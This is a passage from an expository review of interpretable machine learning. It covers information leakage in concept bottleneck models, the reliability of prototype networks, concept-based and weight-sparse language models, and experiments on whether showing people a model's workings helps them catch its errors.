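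With shuffled labels, a hard model and Park's own design, which also uses yes-or-no concepts, both had an accuracy of 1.0%. A model that represents relationships between concepts scored 5.0%. A label-free model, which learns its concepts from CLIP instead of human annotations, scored 65.3%, about the same as its 64.8% with unshuffled labels. Its 892 concept names therefore made no visible difference to its accuracy. Its second stage could predict the category from 892 continuous values, much as Mahinpei and colleagues' second stage had used random concepts.

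The test is somewhat unfair to the label-free method, which normally discards concepts that its first stage cannot predict well. Park switched off this filter because it would have removed every shuffled concept. The result also shows only that the model can do without meaningful concepts, and a model trained on the original labels might still use them. But Park also tested models with unshuffled labels on a dataset with ten categories. When Park revealed the reference values of 50 randomly chosen concepts to these models, the label-free model's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8%, while the hard model's rose from 86.8% to 89.3%. This suggests that the label-free model depended on leaked information even when its concepts had the right names.

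### When interventions help

Interventions work much better when the concepts are well chosen. In the robot task, a standard concept model that used the concepts in the true rule classified 84.5% of robots correctly without help, compared with 88% for an ordinary neural network. The concept model reached 92.0% with perfect corrections, such as those from a person who could reliably check body parts.

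Skirzyński and colleagues then replaced the concept for foot shape with concepts for six specific kinds of foot that appeared in the training images. In the test set, 40% of the robots had other kinds. Even after someone corrected every listed concept, the model's accuracy was only 85.7%, because the list had no concepts for those other kinds.

It also matters which concepts the person gets wrong. The researchers compared a simulated expert, who was right about each concept 80% of the time, with a language model that was right about 80% of the time on average. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correction. The expert's answers gave 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections gave, while the language model's gave 11%. No people took part, so the study does not show how accurate real experts would be.

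Improving a model's unaided accuracy can make corrections less useful. The first stage could not detect knees, so the researchers stopped the second stage from using them. Unaided accuracy rose, but the gain from correcting every concept fell from about 8 points to 1 or 2. A designer who compared only unaided accuracy would have chosen the model that benefits less from a person's corrections.

Park's design makes each correction more useful by representing which concepts tend to occur together. A bird with a black crown usually has a black throat, so confirming the crown also raises the model's estimate that the throat is black. On the bird data, five corrections raised accuracy from 72.4% to 96.9%, while a standard hard model reached 76.8% after the same number. This dataset suits the method because each species has a fixed set of concept labels, so a few correct answers can nearly identify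 it.

### Repairs and their cost in accuracy

The most direct fix is to pass only yes-or-no concepts to the second stage. In the sparrow example, 0.93 and 0.97 both become 1, so the difference between them is lost. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the label. A soft model, which passes on the scores themselves, still predicted the label accurately. A hard model, which passes on only yes or no, was about 50% accurate, as it should be when the concepts are uninformative.

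Hard concepts discard information about uncertainty along with leaked information. The same paper recovers some of the uncertainty information by running the first stage several times with random parts switched off, then averaging the results from the yes-or-no answers. Averaging the original decimals instead appeared to let leakage back in.

Yes-or-no concepts can be cheap. In Park's comparisons, a standard hard model was 0.3 points less accurate than a soft one on birds, 0.8 points on the ten-category images and 1.3 points on the 100-category images. But these datasets have between 112 and 892 concepts. The cost is far higher when the list leaves out something important, as in the clothing data:

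| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 92.7% |
| Standard soft concept bottleneck | 91.2% |
| Prediction from the true concepts | 60.0% |
| Two designs with yes-or-no concepts | 52.3% and 57.7% |
| Structured model without a side channel | 57.1% |
| Structured model with a side channel | 92.4% |

Even limiting concepts to yes-or-no answers may not stop leakage completely. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more information about the digit images than they expected. Each answer divides the images into two groups, and combining enough answers can narrow down which digit an image shows.

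Almudévar and colleagues instead add an information penalty to training. For a yes-or-no concept, the target score is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from the target. Sparrows and finches both have wings, so the penalty pulls their wing scores towards 3. Someone correcting a concept can then use the target score, which solves the problem of choosing a value. The designer has to choose the penalty's strength, since a weak penalty would leave some leakage. The method also cannot add concepts missing from the list. Almudévar and colleagues accept that the chosen list limits how far any design can reduce the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

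The structured model in the table comes from Kalampalikis and colleagues. The designer specifies which concepts may affect each category, so the prediction for a T-shirt can depend on "tops" but not on "shoes". In one comparison, a version without these restrictions reached 90.3% accuracy, while the restricted version reached 57.3%, no higher than with the true concepts. This suggests that the unrestricted version carried the missing information through irrelevant concepts. In principle, the decimals of the "tops" score could still separate T-shirts from pullovers, but the experiment showed no sign of this.

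A side channel restores the lost accuracy by letting information from the image reach the label without passing through the concepts. To keep the model from relying on this channel too much, Kalampalikis and colleagues randomly switch it off during training. They also estimate how much of the model's predictive power comes from the concepts, and require that share to be more than half. In the clothing task, the side channel was most active for categories that the concepts could not separate, such as T-shirts and shirts, and almost constant for trousers and dresses.

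This is more honest than hiding the information in the decimals, because a reader can see that an unnamed source contributed. But the reader still does not know what that source detected, and a model can pass the test even when almost half of its predictive power comes from that source. Language models built around concepts can have the same problem.

A model that uses only the eight clothing concepts can reach just 60% accuracy, even with their true values, so no repair could confine the standard model to those concepts and keep its 91% accuracy. The designer has to add concepts, accept lower accuracy, or let the model use information beyond the concepts.

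### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that these models should be allowed to use information from outside their concept lists. A concept list is complete if I(Y;X | C) is close to zero, meaning that the image adds almost no information about the label once the concepts are known. Real lists rarely meet this condition, because labelling every image is expensive and designers cannot foresee every concept they will need. A list without "scales", for example, makes it hard to recognise reptiles. An accurate model then has to use information from outside the list, so it matters where the model stores that information.

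Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. They divide each concept's internal representation into the part that an intervention changes and a remainder, and R stands for all the remainders together:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y;R | C) ≈ I(Y;X | C). The remainders contain all the information about the label that the image has and the concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** the part that an intervention changes contains what its concept contributes to predicting the label, so changing it has the effect that the concept should have.

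The decimals of "has wings" fail these conditions because confirming the wings sets the value to 1, which erases the information about the species. If the model kept "has wings" at 1 and stored the species clue in a separate number, an intervention would do no harm.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that measures the label loss after every concept has been set to its true value. The second stage then has to predict well from the true concepts and the remainders. The paper proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency under certain assumptions, including that localisation already holds. The argument for localisation is a hypothesis that networks tend to find simple solutions, and that using the corrected value is simpler than learning to store the same concept again elsewhere.

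The main experiment uses the bird data with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model with those 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values, trained with the extra term, identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the unnamed values. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, and the model with unnamed values was also more accurate on average as someone corrected more concepts. Without the extra term, the same kind of model hardly improved when someone corrected its concepts.

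Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights in each model for each species. The leaky model shared an average of 4.31 of the five with the independently trained model. Two independently trained models with different random starting points shared 4.45, while a leaky model without the extra term shared only 2.01 with the independent one. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a well-trained leaky model uses the concepts much as a model without leakage does, and argues that critics cannot test the claim that leakage reduces interpretability until they define interpretability.

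These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins interventions, and the robot benchmark gives them some support. On the incomplete concept list, the concept embedding model leaked more than the standard model but was more accurate with any number of perfect corrections. It was trained with random interventions, which approximates Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term. But it did not fully make up for the missing concept. A separate program could recover the shape of unfamiliar feet from the model's internal values with 99% accuracy, yet the second stage made little use of this information. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that interventions on leaky models can fail when new data differ from the training data, and takes seriously the risk that models will learn misleading shortcuts, but treats that risk as a general problem of neural networks.

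The defence of interpretability is much weaker because the comparison of weights covers only the five largest for each species, and 500 smaller weights can together have a large effect. The 26-point gap in accuracy suggests that the unnamed values matter a great deal, but a reader who sees only the 22 concepts cannot tell which predictions depended on those values.

A model without leakage can fully explain its predictions even if its concept list is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga disputes this, but the objection confuses explaining the model's prediction with explaining the bird's species. The independently trained model gets more than half the birds wrong, and its 22 concepts often cannot account for the true species. But a reader could calculate its prediction, right or wrong, from the 22 values it displays, which would not be possible with the same 22 values from the leaky model. Simulatability,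 in Lipton's sense, therefore provides the testable definition Espinosa Zarlenga asks for, and the leaky model does worse on it.

Many users would still reasonably prefer a model that is right 73% of the time and responds to corrections, even if its explanation is incomplete. Its designer should say that it decides only partly from its concepts. Otherwise, a radiologist might assume that a prediction rests entirely on the listed findings and not check the rest of the image for other features that contributed.

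Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage to improve the concept list. If a soft model is much more accurate than a hard one, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task or too coarse, and experts can look for better ones. This is slow and expensive, because every new concept needs a label for each training image. But it can raise accuracy while keeping the decision based on concepts that a person can name and check.

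## Do other neural networks built to be interpretable show their real reasons?

Concept bottleneck models need people to choose the concepts and label training images with them. Prototype networks avoid this work by explaining predictions with pictures. A user who asks why a network identified a bird as a cardinal sees parts of the bird beside parts of training images that the network scored as similar. Researchers have also built language models to be interpretable, either by routing predictions through named concepts or by removing most of the connections between neurons.

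### How a prototype network classifies an image

Chen and colleagues called their network ProtoPNet. It begins with an ordinary neural network that converts a photograph into a grid, often seven squares by seven, with a list of numbers for each square. A prototype is a list of the same length. The usual version for 200 bird species has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the closest list from a training image of the same species, so it can show users the patch the prototype came from.

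To classify a new photograph, the network measures the squared distance d² between each prototype and each square, then converts it to a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and an exact match gives 9.2. The network takes each prototype's highest score anywhere in the photograph, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results for each species. If a cardinal's crest prototype scores 4 and its wing prototype scores 2, both with a weight of 1, they add 6 to the total for cardinals. The network predicts the species with the highest total.

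Chen and colleagues compare this process to an ornithologist pointing out the parts of a bird that identify it. The final sum is as easy to check as that of an additive model. But an ordinary neural network computes the numbers behind each score, and the user sees only two patches and their similarity score. If both patches show a red head, the score might reflect the colour, the shape or the texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* tries to resolve this by explaining the prototypes with a separate method after training, which is the kind of post-hoc explanation the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

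### Similar to the network but not to people

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) argues that people can interpret ProtoPNet only if it scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. The paper shows that ProtoPNet can score patches as similar when they look different to a person, and as different when they look similar.

To make the network match patches that look different, the researchers took correctly classified photographs and changed some pixels by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for people to notice. A program chose changes that would move a prototype's best match to another part of the photograph. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph. After the change, it matched the bird's stomach with an even higher score, and the network still predicted the right species.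 The researchers tried to move the matches of the five highest-scoring prototypes in each of 200 photographs. They moved at least one match in 99.5% of the photographs for one version of the network and 93.0% for another.

Most neural networks are vulnerable to noise designed to fool them, and such noise is unlikely to occur by chance. The experiment still shows that someone could tamper with an explanation without changing the prediction, so checking the predictions would not reveal the tampering.

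Their other experiment is more realistic. They saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if a dataset combined several sources. When the test photographs followed the same pattern, three versions of ProtoPNet were 80% to 82% accurate. They were only 45% to 50% accurate on the original, uncompressed test photographs. The networks had evidently learned to use traces of compression to recognise species. Similarity scores also fell sharply when the traces disappeared, although the birds looked the same.

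A user would have seen a plausible match between two wings and no sign that compression mattered. Reliance on compression is harder to spot than some Covid-19 networks' reliance on printed text, because a person can recognise text in a highlighted patch.

In both experiments, the scores correctly describe the network's calculation, but a reader is mistaken to infer that a high score means the patches share something a person would notice. Leakage in concept models causes the same kind of mistake.

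Hoffmann and colleagues also tested remedies. Training on deliberately altered images reduced the success rate of their noise to 34.0% and 27.0% in the two networks, but lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Their remedy for the JPEG problem, randomly compressing training images from every species, worked better. Accuracy was then between 74% and 78% with or without compression, although some erratic changes in similarity remained. However, a developer would have to suspect compression to think of this remedy.

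### Can people tell when a prototype network is wrong?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people judge an image classifier's predictions. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The main studies used bird photographs and hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

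The researchers compared four methods: ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, BagNet and Grad-CAM. ProtoTree is a decision tree that checks at each step whether a prototype is present. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions and displays it as a heatmap. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method that produces saliency maps for ordinary networks.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and tried to choose the correct one. Guessing in this second task would be right 25% of the time. The last column covers photographs that the model had classified correctly.

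| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct choice out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, so the explanations were too weak to expose most errors. Kim and colleagues attribute this trust to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for an answer one already has. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, so the study can't show how much of the trust came from the explanations. People may tend to agree with a computer even when it gives no explanation.

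ProtoPNet did best at helping people reject wrong predictions, but Grad-CAM did best in the task with four choices. This is some evidence against the view that built-in explanations are more useful than post-hoc ones, although Kim and colleagues adapted the task to each method, so the scores are not strictly comparable. When the network was wrong, participants using Grad-CAM in that task found the right answer 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The researchers did not run this version of the task for the prototype networks.

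Participants seem to have had trouble with prototypes because they judged similarity differently from the models. Their ratings of how alike the matched patches were had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. Decision trees probably weren't the difficulty, because participants scored 86.5% on questions about a simple ordinary tree.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises these studies for hiding the similarity scores, grouping the prototypes by class in a way that many of these networks do not, and asking for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. Participants did see simplified ProtoPNet explanations. The full explanation of one prediction contains ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights. Seeing the scores might have helped people work out which species the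 network would choose, but a high score can also support a wrong prediction.

Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because the full versions had been too much for participants in earlier trials. The full ProtoTree has 511 questions, and participants answered only the last two on a path. The results therefore come from easier versions of both prototype networks. On the other hand, the participants were not bird experts, and an ornithologist might reject a false match more readily.

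Participants still valued explanations. On average, they said a model without them would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

### What the prototypes respond to

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, compared ProtoPNet with two later designs, ProtoPool and PIPNet, on four image datasets. They used 22 measures of properties that should make such networks easier to interpret, but did not test the networks with people.

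For a typical bird photograph, about 1,350 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes scored more than a tenth as high as the top one. But 99.3% of the weights in the final sum were zero, so only about 14 prototypes affect each species' total. A patient reader could check the total for the predicted species, but to see why it scored higher than the other 199, they would have to check those totals too.

The prototypes also rarely stood for one thing. Schlinge and colleagues could often guess what a prototype represented from a single photograph, but the guess tended to fail when they compared that photograph with the closest training image. Across the test photographs, one prototype typically covered several parts of the object. This was true of all three networks and undermines the idea that a prototype has a fixed meaning users can learn.

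PIPNet did best overall. It is trained to assign two altered versions of the same image patch to the same prototype. It also allows only positive weights, so a prototype can count towards a species but never against it. On the bird photographs, PIPNet was 74.0% accurate, compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet, and only about 68 prototypes were active at once. Its prototypes were also the most stable when the researchers slightly changed the photographs' colours, sharpness and compression, as similar changes had disrupted ProtoPNet in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment. However, stable prototypes did not necessarily have a clear meaning, and on two datasets PIPNet's prototypes often focused on the background.

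The researchers trained all three networks under similar conditions, which made them less accurate than in the original papers. They also gave PIPNet a much coarser grid than its designers had chosen, so the original version might have clearer prototypes. Schlinge and colleagues mention another fix, which is to show several training examples for each prototype instead of one. A reader could then see what the examples have in common, or that they have little in common.

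### Language models with named concepts

Steerling-8B, the language model that Madsen and colleagues built, gives every possible word a score with three parts:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model has 33,732 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones, which it learned without labels. Each concept's contribution is exact, so a reader could see, for instance, how much "Mediterranean cuisine" added to the score for "olive".

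Madsen and colleagues found that concepts made up about 88% of the total size of these contributions. But this figure includes the unnamed concepts, so the share that a reader can identify by name may be much lower. The unnamed concepts and the remainder carry information that the named concepts miss, as the side channel did in the clothing task.

The sum also explains only the last step. Before it, a large transformer, the type of network behind most language models, determines how active each concept is. The concept layer holds only about 4% of the model's parameters. A reader can learn that "Mediterranean cuisine" made "olive" more likely without learning how the model arrived at that concept. The model also comes with one method for estimating which input words mattered and another for retrieving training passages similar to the output. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages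 caused the output.

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people could control the model through its concepts. Near the end of the main training run, they strengthened 72 randomly chosen concepts and had another language model grade the resulting text. The average score for the concept's presence rose from 0.03 to 1.07 out of 2, but text quality fell from 1.11 to 0.97. Asking for the concept in the prompt gave a better balance of the two. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any strength. They concluded that the model had not learned to respond to such changes, and they trained it on them in a later stage.

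In their study with people, nine annotators saw lists of words typical of the training passages tagged with each concept. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found them incoherent in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written the names. Names written by a language model averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and less than 3 for the names of similar but different concepts.

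The names therefore suit the passages. But the word lists came from the training text, so the study does not show that the values inside Steerling-8B mean what their names suggest. To check this, the researchers had a language model compare each name with the words its concept promotes most, and the average match was 3.77 out of 5. A concept could score well on this test and still leak information. Neither test measures whether a user can predict the model's output or notice its errors.

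The leakage experiments on image models show that *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) goes too far in claiming that a concept bottleneck "guarantees that the reasoning process is grounded in the defined concepts". The same doubt applies to *Concept Layers* (2025), which proposes inserting concept layers into existing language models so that people can inspect and change them.

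### Language models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model's whole computation readable. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

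They then studied 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they used a program to search for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later part of the model uses the detector to locate the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, which determines the closing mark. Across the tasks, the circuits still worked when the researchers froze the rest of the model at its average values, but performance collapsed when they disabled the circuits.

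The best evidence comes from a circuit that decides how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a list inside another list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake. Predicting an error on new inputs is a much stricter test of an explanation than checking whether two patches look alike.

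The readers here were the researchers themselves. They spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. They measured interpretability mainly by the number of connections in a circuit, and they accept that this does not fully capture whether a person can understand it. Even the main parts of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without already knowing the task.

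Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not found a way to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights, including those in one of Gao and colleagues' models. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. Weight-sparse models are therefore closer to being decomposable, in Lipton's sense. They are still far from simulatable, because even someone who understood every weight would have to combine a huge number of them to work out a prediction.

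## Does seeing inside a simple model help people catch its mistakes?

The apartment-price formula has no learned concepts or prototypes that could carry hidden information, and anyone can work out its predictions with simple arithmetic. If reading a model helps people notice its errors, it should help with this one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They posted the results in 2018 and published them in 2021.

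### One model, presented in four ways

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side with a model's help. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment: its bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distances from the subway and a school. Half of those with a model had one that used only bathrooms and floor area, and the other half had one that used all eight. Within each half, some people saw the model's coefficients and the rest saw a black box. The first two experiments also had a group with no model.

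The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000, and showed everyone the rounded figure. Had the predictions differed, people might have trusted one model more because it was more accurate. With one exception, described below, any difference in behaviour between the groups had to come from how the model looked.

Even participants given the black box had to say correctly, before starting, how many of the eight facts the model used. The experiments therefore test the effect of seeing the coefficients, and provide little evidence about people who know nothing about a model.

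In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online began with ten practice apartments. For each one, those with a model saw its prediction of the price, gave their own estimate and then learned the real price. Participants then saw twelve new apartments without learning the real prices. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The gap between their guess and the prediction measures how well they could simulate the model, and the gap between their own estimate and the prediction measures how closely they followed it.

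### What the model does with a third bathroom

The first ten of the twelve new apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the researchers added an even stranger one in the fourth experiment. The table compares all three with an ordinary apartment from the practice round.

| Apartment | Prediction of the two-feature model | Actual price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bedroom, 1 bathroom, 750 square feet | $840,000 | $849,000 |
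| 1 bedroom, 2 bathrooms, 750 square feet | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 726 square feet | $1,516,000 | none (invented) |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 350 square feet | $1,140,000 | none (invented) |

The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever else the apartment contains. The first two apartments have the same floor area, so the second bathroom accounts for the whole difference between their predictions. In the 726-square-foot apartment, the three bathrooms contribute $1,050,000 to the prediction. The eight-feature model takes bedrooms into account but makes nearly the same mistake. It gives bedrooms and bathrooms separate weights, so it cannot represent that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom home.

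Someone who could see the $350,000 might have spotted the problem at once. But the researchers did not predict that this would happen, because understanding how a model reached its answer might also make a person more willing to accept it.

### The first two experiments

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, as the researchers had expected. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even the people with black boxes, though this finding came from an analysis the researchers had not planned. People with a black box had only the practice apartments to go by, so the result suggests that a long formula can be less useful for guessing a model's predictions than a few remembered examples.

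On ordinary apartments, people who saw the short formula did not follow the model more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. Following it more closely would have helped them. People with a model made smaller errors than people without one, but the model alone made smaller errors still. In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula also said they were slightly more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this.

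When people priced the invented three-bathroom apartment, those who saw the model's coefficients stayed closest to its inflated prediction of $1.5 million. All the groups with a model gave higher prices than the group without one. The apartment had no real price, so the researchers could measure only how far people's estimates were from the prediction, but a lower estimate was almost certainly more accurate.

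The results for the real two-bathroom apartment were less clear. This is the exception mentioned above, where the two models' rounded predictions differed by $100,000. The groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the predictions, but people who saw coefficients made estimates further from the actual price. People without any model made the best estimates.

Participants from elsewhere in the United States might have accepted $1.5 million because they didn't know what a Manhattan apartment costs. The second experiment tested this with 750 new participants by dividing all the prices by ten, which brought them close to the national median. The results closely matched those of the first experiment, and people who saw coefficients again corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less.

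### Making an estimate before seeing the model

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard anything about a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw their own first estimate and the model's prediction, and gave a final estimate. This allowed the researchers to calculate a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

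If someone first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,500,000 and settles on $1,010,000, they have moved $210,000 of a possible $700,000, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 1 means they adopted the prediction, and 0 means they ignored it.

People who saw the two-feature formula did not give the model significantly more or less weight than people with the eight-feature black box. But the two models differed both in their number of features and in whether people could see how they worked. When the researchers tested these differences separately, showing coefficients had a significant effect, and the reported statistics imply that people gave visible models somewhat more weight. But the equivalent statistics from the first experiment imply that people followed visible models a little less closely on ordinary apartments. There is no consistent sign that seeing coefficients makes people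 follow a model when they should.

On the odd apartments, people who saw the coefficients were no longer worse at correcting the model than people with a black box, and they did better than the people who saw coefficients in the first two experiments.

A pilot study shows why the order matters. Participants estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction for it. Those who had seen the two-feature formula gave first estimates unusually close to predictions they had not yet seen. The researchers suspect that they had learned the values $350,000 and $1,000 from earlier apartments and begun to use them. An easily learned formula may therefore make a person's judgement less independent of the model, which is a drawback when the person is supposed to check it.

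### Pointing out the odd apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had two explanations for why the harm appeared in some experiments but not others. One was *information overload*, meaning that people who saw the coefficients might have overlooked the strange combination of rooms. People in the third experiment had already looked at each apartment without the coefficients to distract them.

The other was *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final price estimate with their guess of the model's prediction in front of them. Those who saw the short formula guessed accurately, so the number on their screen for the three-bathroom apartment was very high. Those with a black box often wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and guessed too low. Seeing that lower number may have helped them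 give a more sensible price.

The fourth experiment removed this source of anchoring by dropping the guessing step. It used only the two-feature model, with 800 new participants. Half of them saw a red message beside each of the two three-bathroom apartments. The message said that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take this into account.

The table shows how seeing the coefficients affected people's corrections to the model's prediction for the 726-square-foot apartment in all four experiments. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if seeing the coefficients had no effect.

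| Experiment | Correction by people who saw coefficients, compared with a black box | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | smaller | 0.003 |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | smaller | below 0.001 |
| 3. Own estimate first | no significant difference | 0.85 |
| 4. No warning | smaller | below 0.001 |
| 4. With warning | no significant difference | 0.996 |

The warning improved people's estimates overall. The pattern was similar but slightly less clear for the 350-square-foot apartment. Without a warning, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model less than people who did not. With a warning, the difference was not significant (p = 0.10), though the experiment could have missed a small remaining effect.

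### Is information overload the right explanation?

Anchoring on one's own guess cannot fully explain the harm, because the harm returned in the fourth experiment, when nobody had made a guess. The evidence for overload is more indirect. The warning told people what was odd and asked them to act on it, so it might have improved the estimates of anyone who had accepted the prediction too readily, whatever their reason.

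The formula had only two coefficients and an adjustment factor, so it would also be surprising if it overloaded anyone. If the amount of detail were the main problem, eight coefficients should have done much more harm than two. But the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on error correction, so they dropped the eight-feature model from the fourth experiment. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than the other groups at simulating the model, following it and estimating prices. Overload is a better explanation for that result than for the failure to catch errors.

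Distraction may be a better description, since even a short formula gives people something to look at besides the apartment. Or the formula may have made the price seem justified. A person who sees three bathrooms at $350,000 each has a reason for the $1.5 million that a black box would not give. This would explain why showing just two coefficients was enough to do harm, but the experiments did not test it. It also fits poorly with the results for ordinary apartments, where people who saw the formula did not consistently follow the model more closely.

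Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest three simple remedies: software should flag unusual cases, have people make their own estimate first, and hide the coefficients until someone asks for them. Their third and fourth experiments support the first two, but the last is untested.

### How far the results reach

The harm appeared in three separate samples, and the researchers had predicted its direction before the second experiment, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. It may still be specific to this task. The participants were members of the public who received a flat fee regardless of their accuracy. An estate agent would probably notice that a one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms, whether or not they could see the model's formula. The model was linear, and the researchers note that decision trees or rule lists might give different results.

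All the evidence on error detection also comes from one kind of error. Each odd apartment had too many bathrooms, and the model overpriced every one. A person could see the problem by looking at the apartment alone. Other mistakes, such as a coefficient with the wrong sign, are visible only in the model, and nobody with a black box could find them by inspecting one case.

The participants with the two-feature model also had information that the model didn't use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compare this to the "broken leg problem" in research on decisions. A formula may predict very well whether somebody will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction. To do this well, people have to notice the extra fact and realise that the formula leaves it out. The researchers count an error as detected if a participant gives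 a more accurate price, whether or not the participant knows why the model went wrong.

The researchers themselves did use the coefficients to find the model's weakness. They saw that the formula would put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms and designed the odd apartments to exploit this. They say this would have been harder with a black box. They had time and expertise and were looking for a fault, whereas the participants were trying to price one apartment after another.

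### Showing people more of the model

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran a looser follow-up to see whether such findings generalise. Their 796 participants compared two models that predicted Airbnb prices and chose the one they thought would be more accurate in practice. The researchers had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both in New York, where the Los Angeles model did worse. For each model, participants saw a bar chart of how much each feature mattered.

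When the bars came from ridge regression, a linear model that normally keeps every feature, participants chose correctly 51% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They scored 55% on one version of the data and 47% on another with extra features. With random bars they scored 55% overall, perhaps because they ignored the bars and chose the model with the smaller displayed error. The number of features on the chart, from 1 to 19, had no measurable effect. Participants were judging a whole model instead of a single prediction, but the results give no reason to think that shorter explanations help people recognise a bad model.

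Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, studied unfamiliar cases more systematically. They trained linear models to predict whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, using only defendants aged about 25 or over. Participants then judged older and younger defendants with a model's help. The models were about 10 percentage points less accurate on the younger defendants, but participants agreed with wrong predictions less often for this group, which was missing from the training data.

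Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of showing the model. The simpler display used colours to mark which facts raised or lowered the predicted risk. The interactive display added the coefficients and let people change a defendant's details to see how the prediction changed. People with the interactive display found the model's help more useful but did not make better decisions. They were more likely to name age and race as important, and less likely to identify the features that most affected the model's predictions. They were also wrong more often when they disagreed with the model.

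Both displays revealed something about the model, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people would have done better with a black box. The results do show that people can value access to a model without using that access well. Similarly, most participants in Dervovic and colleagues' study did not notice which models they read better.

### Showing people something they can check

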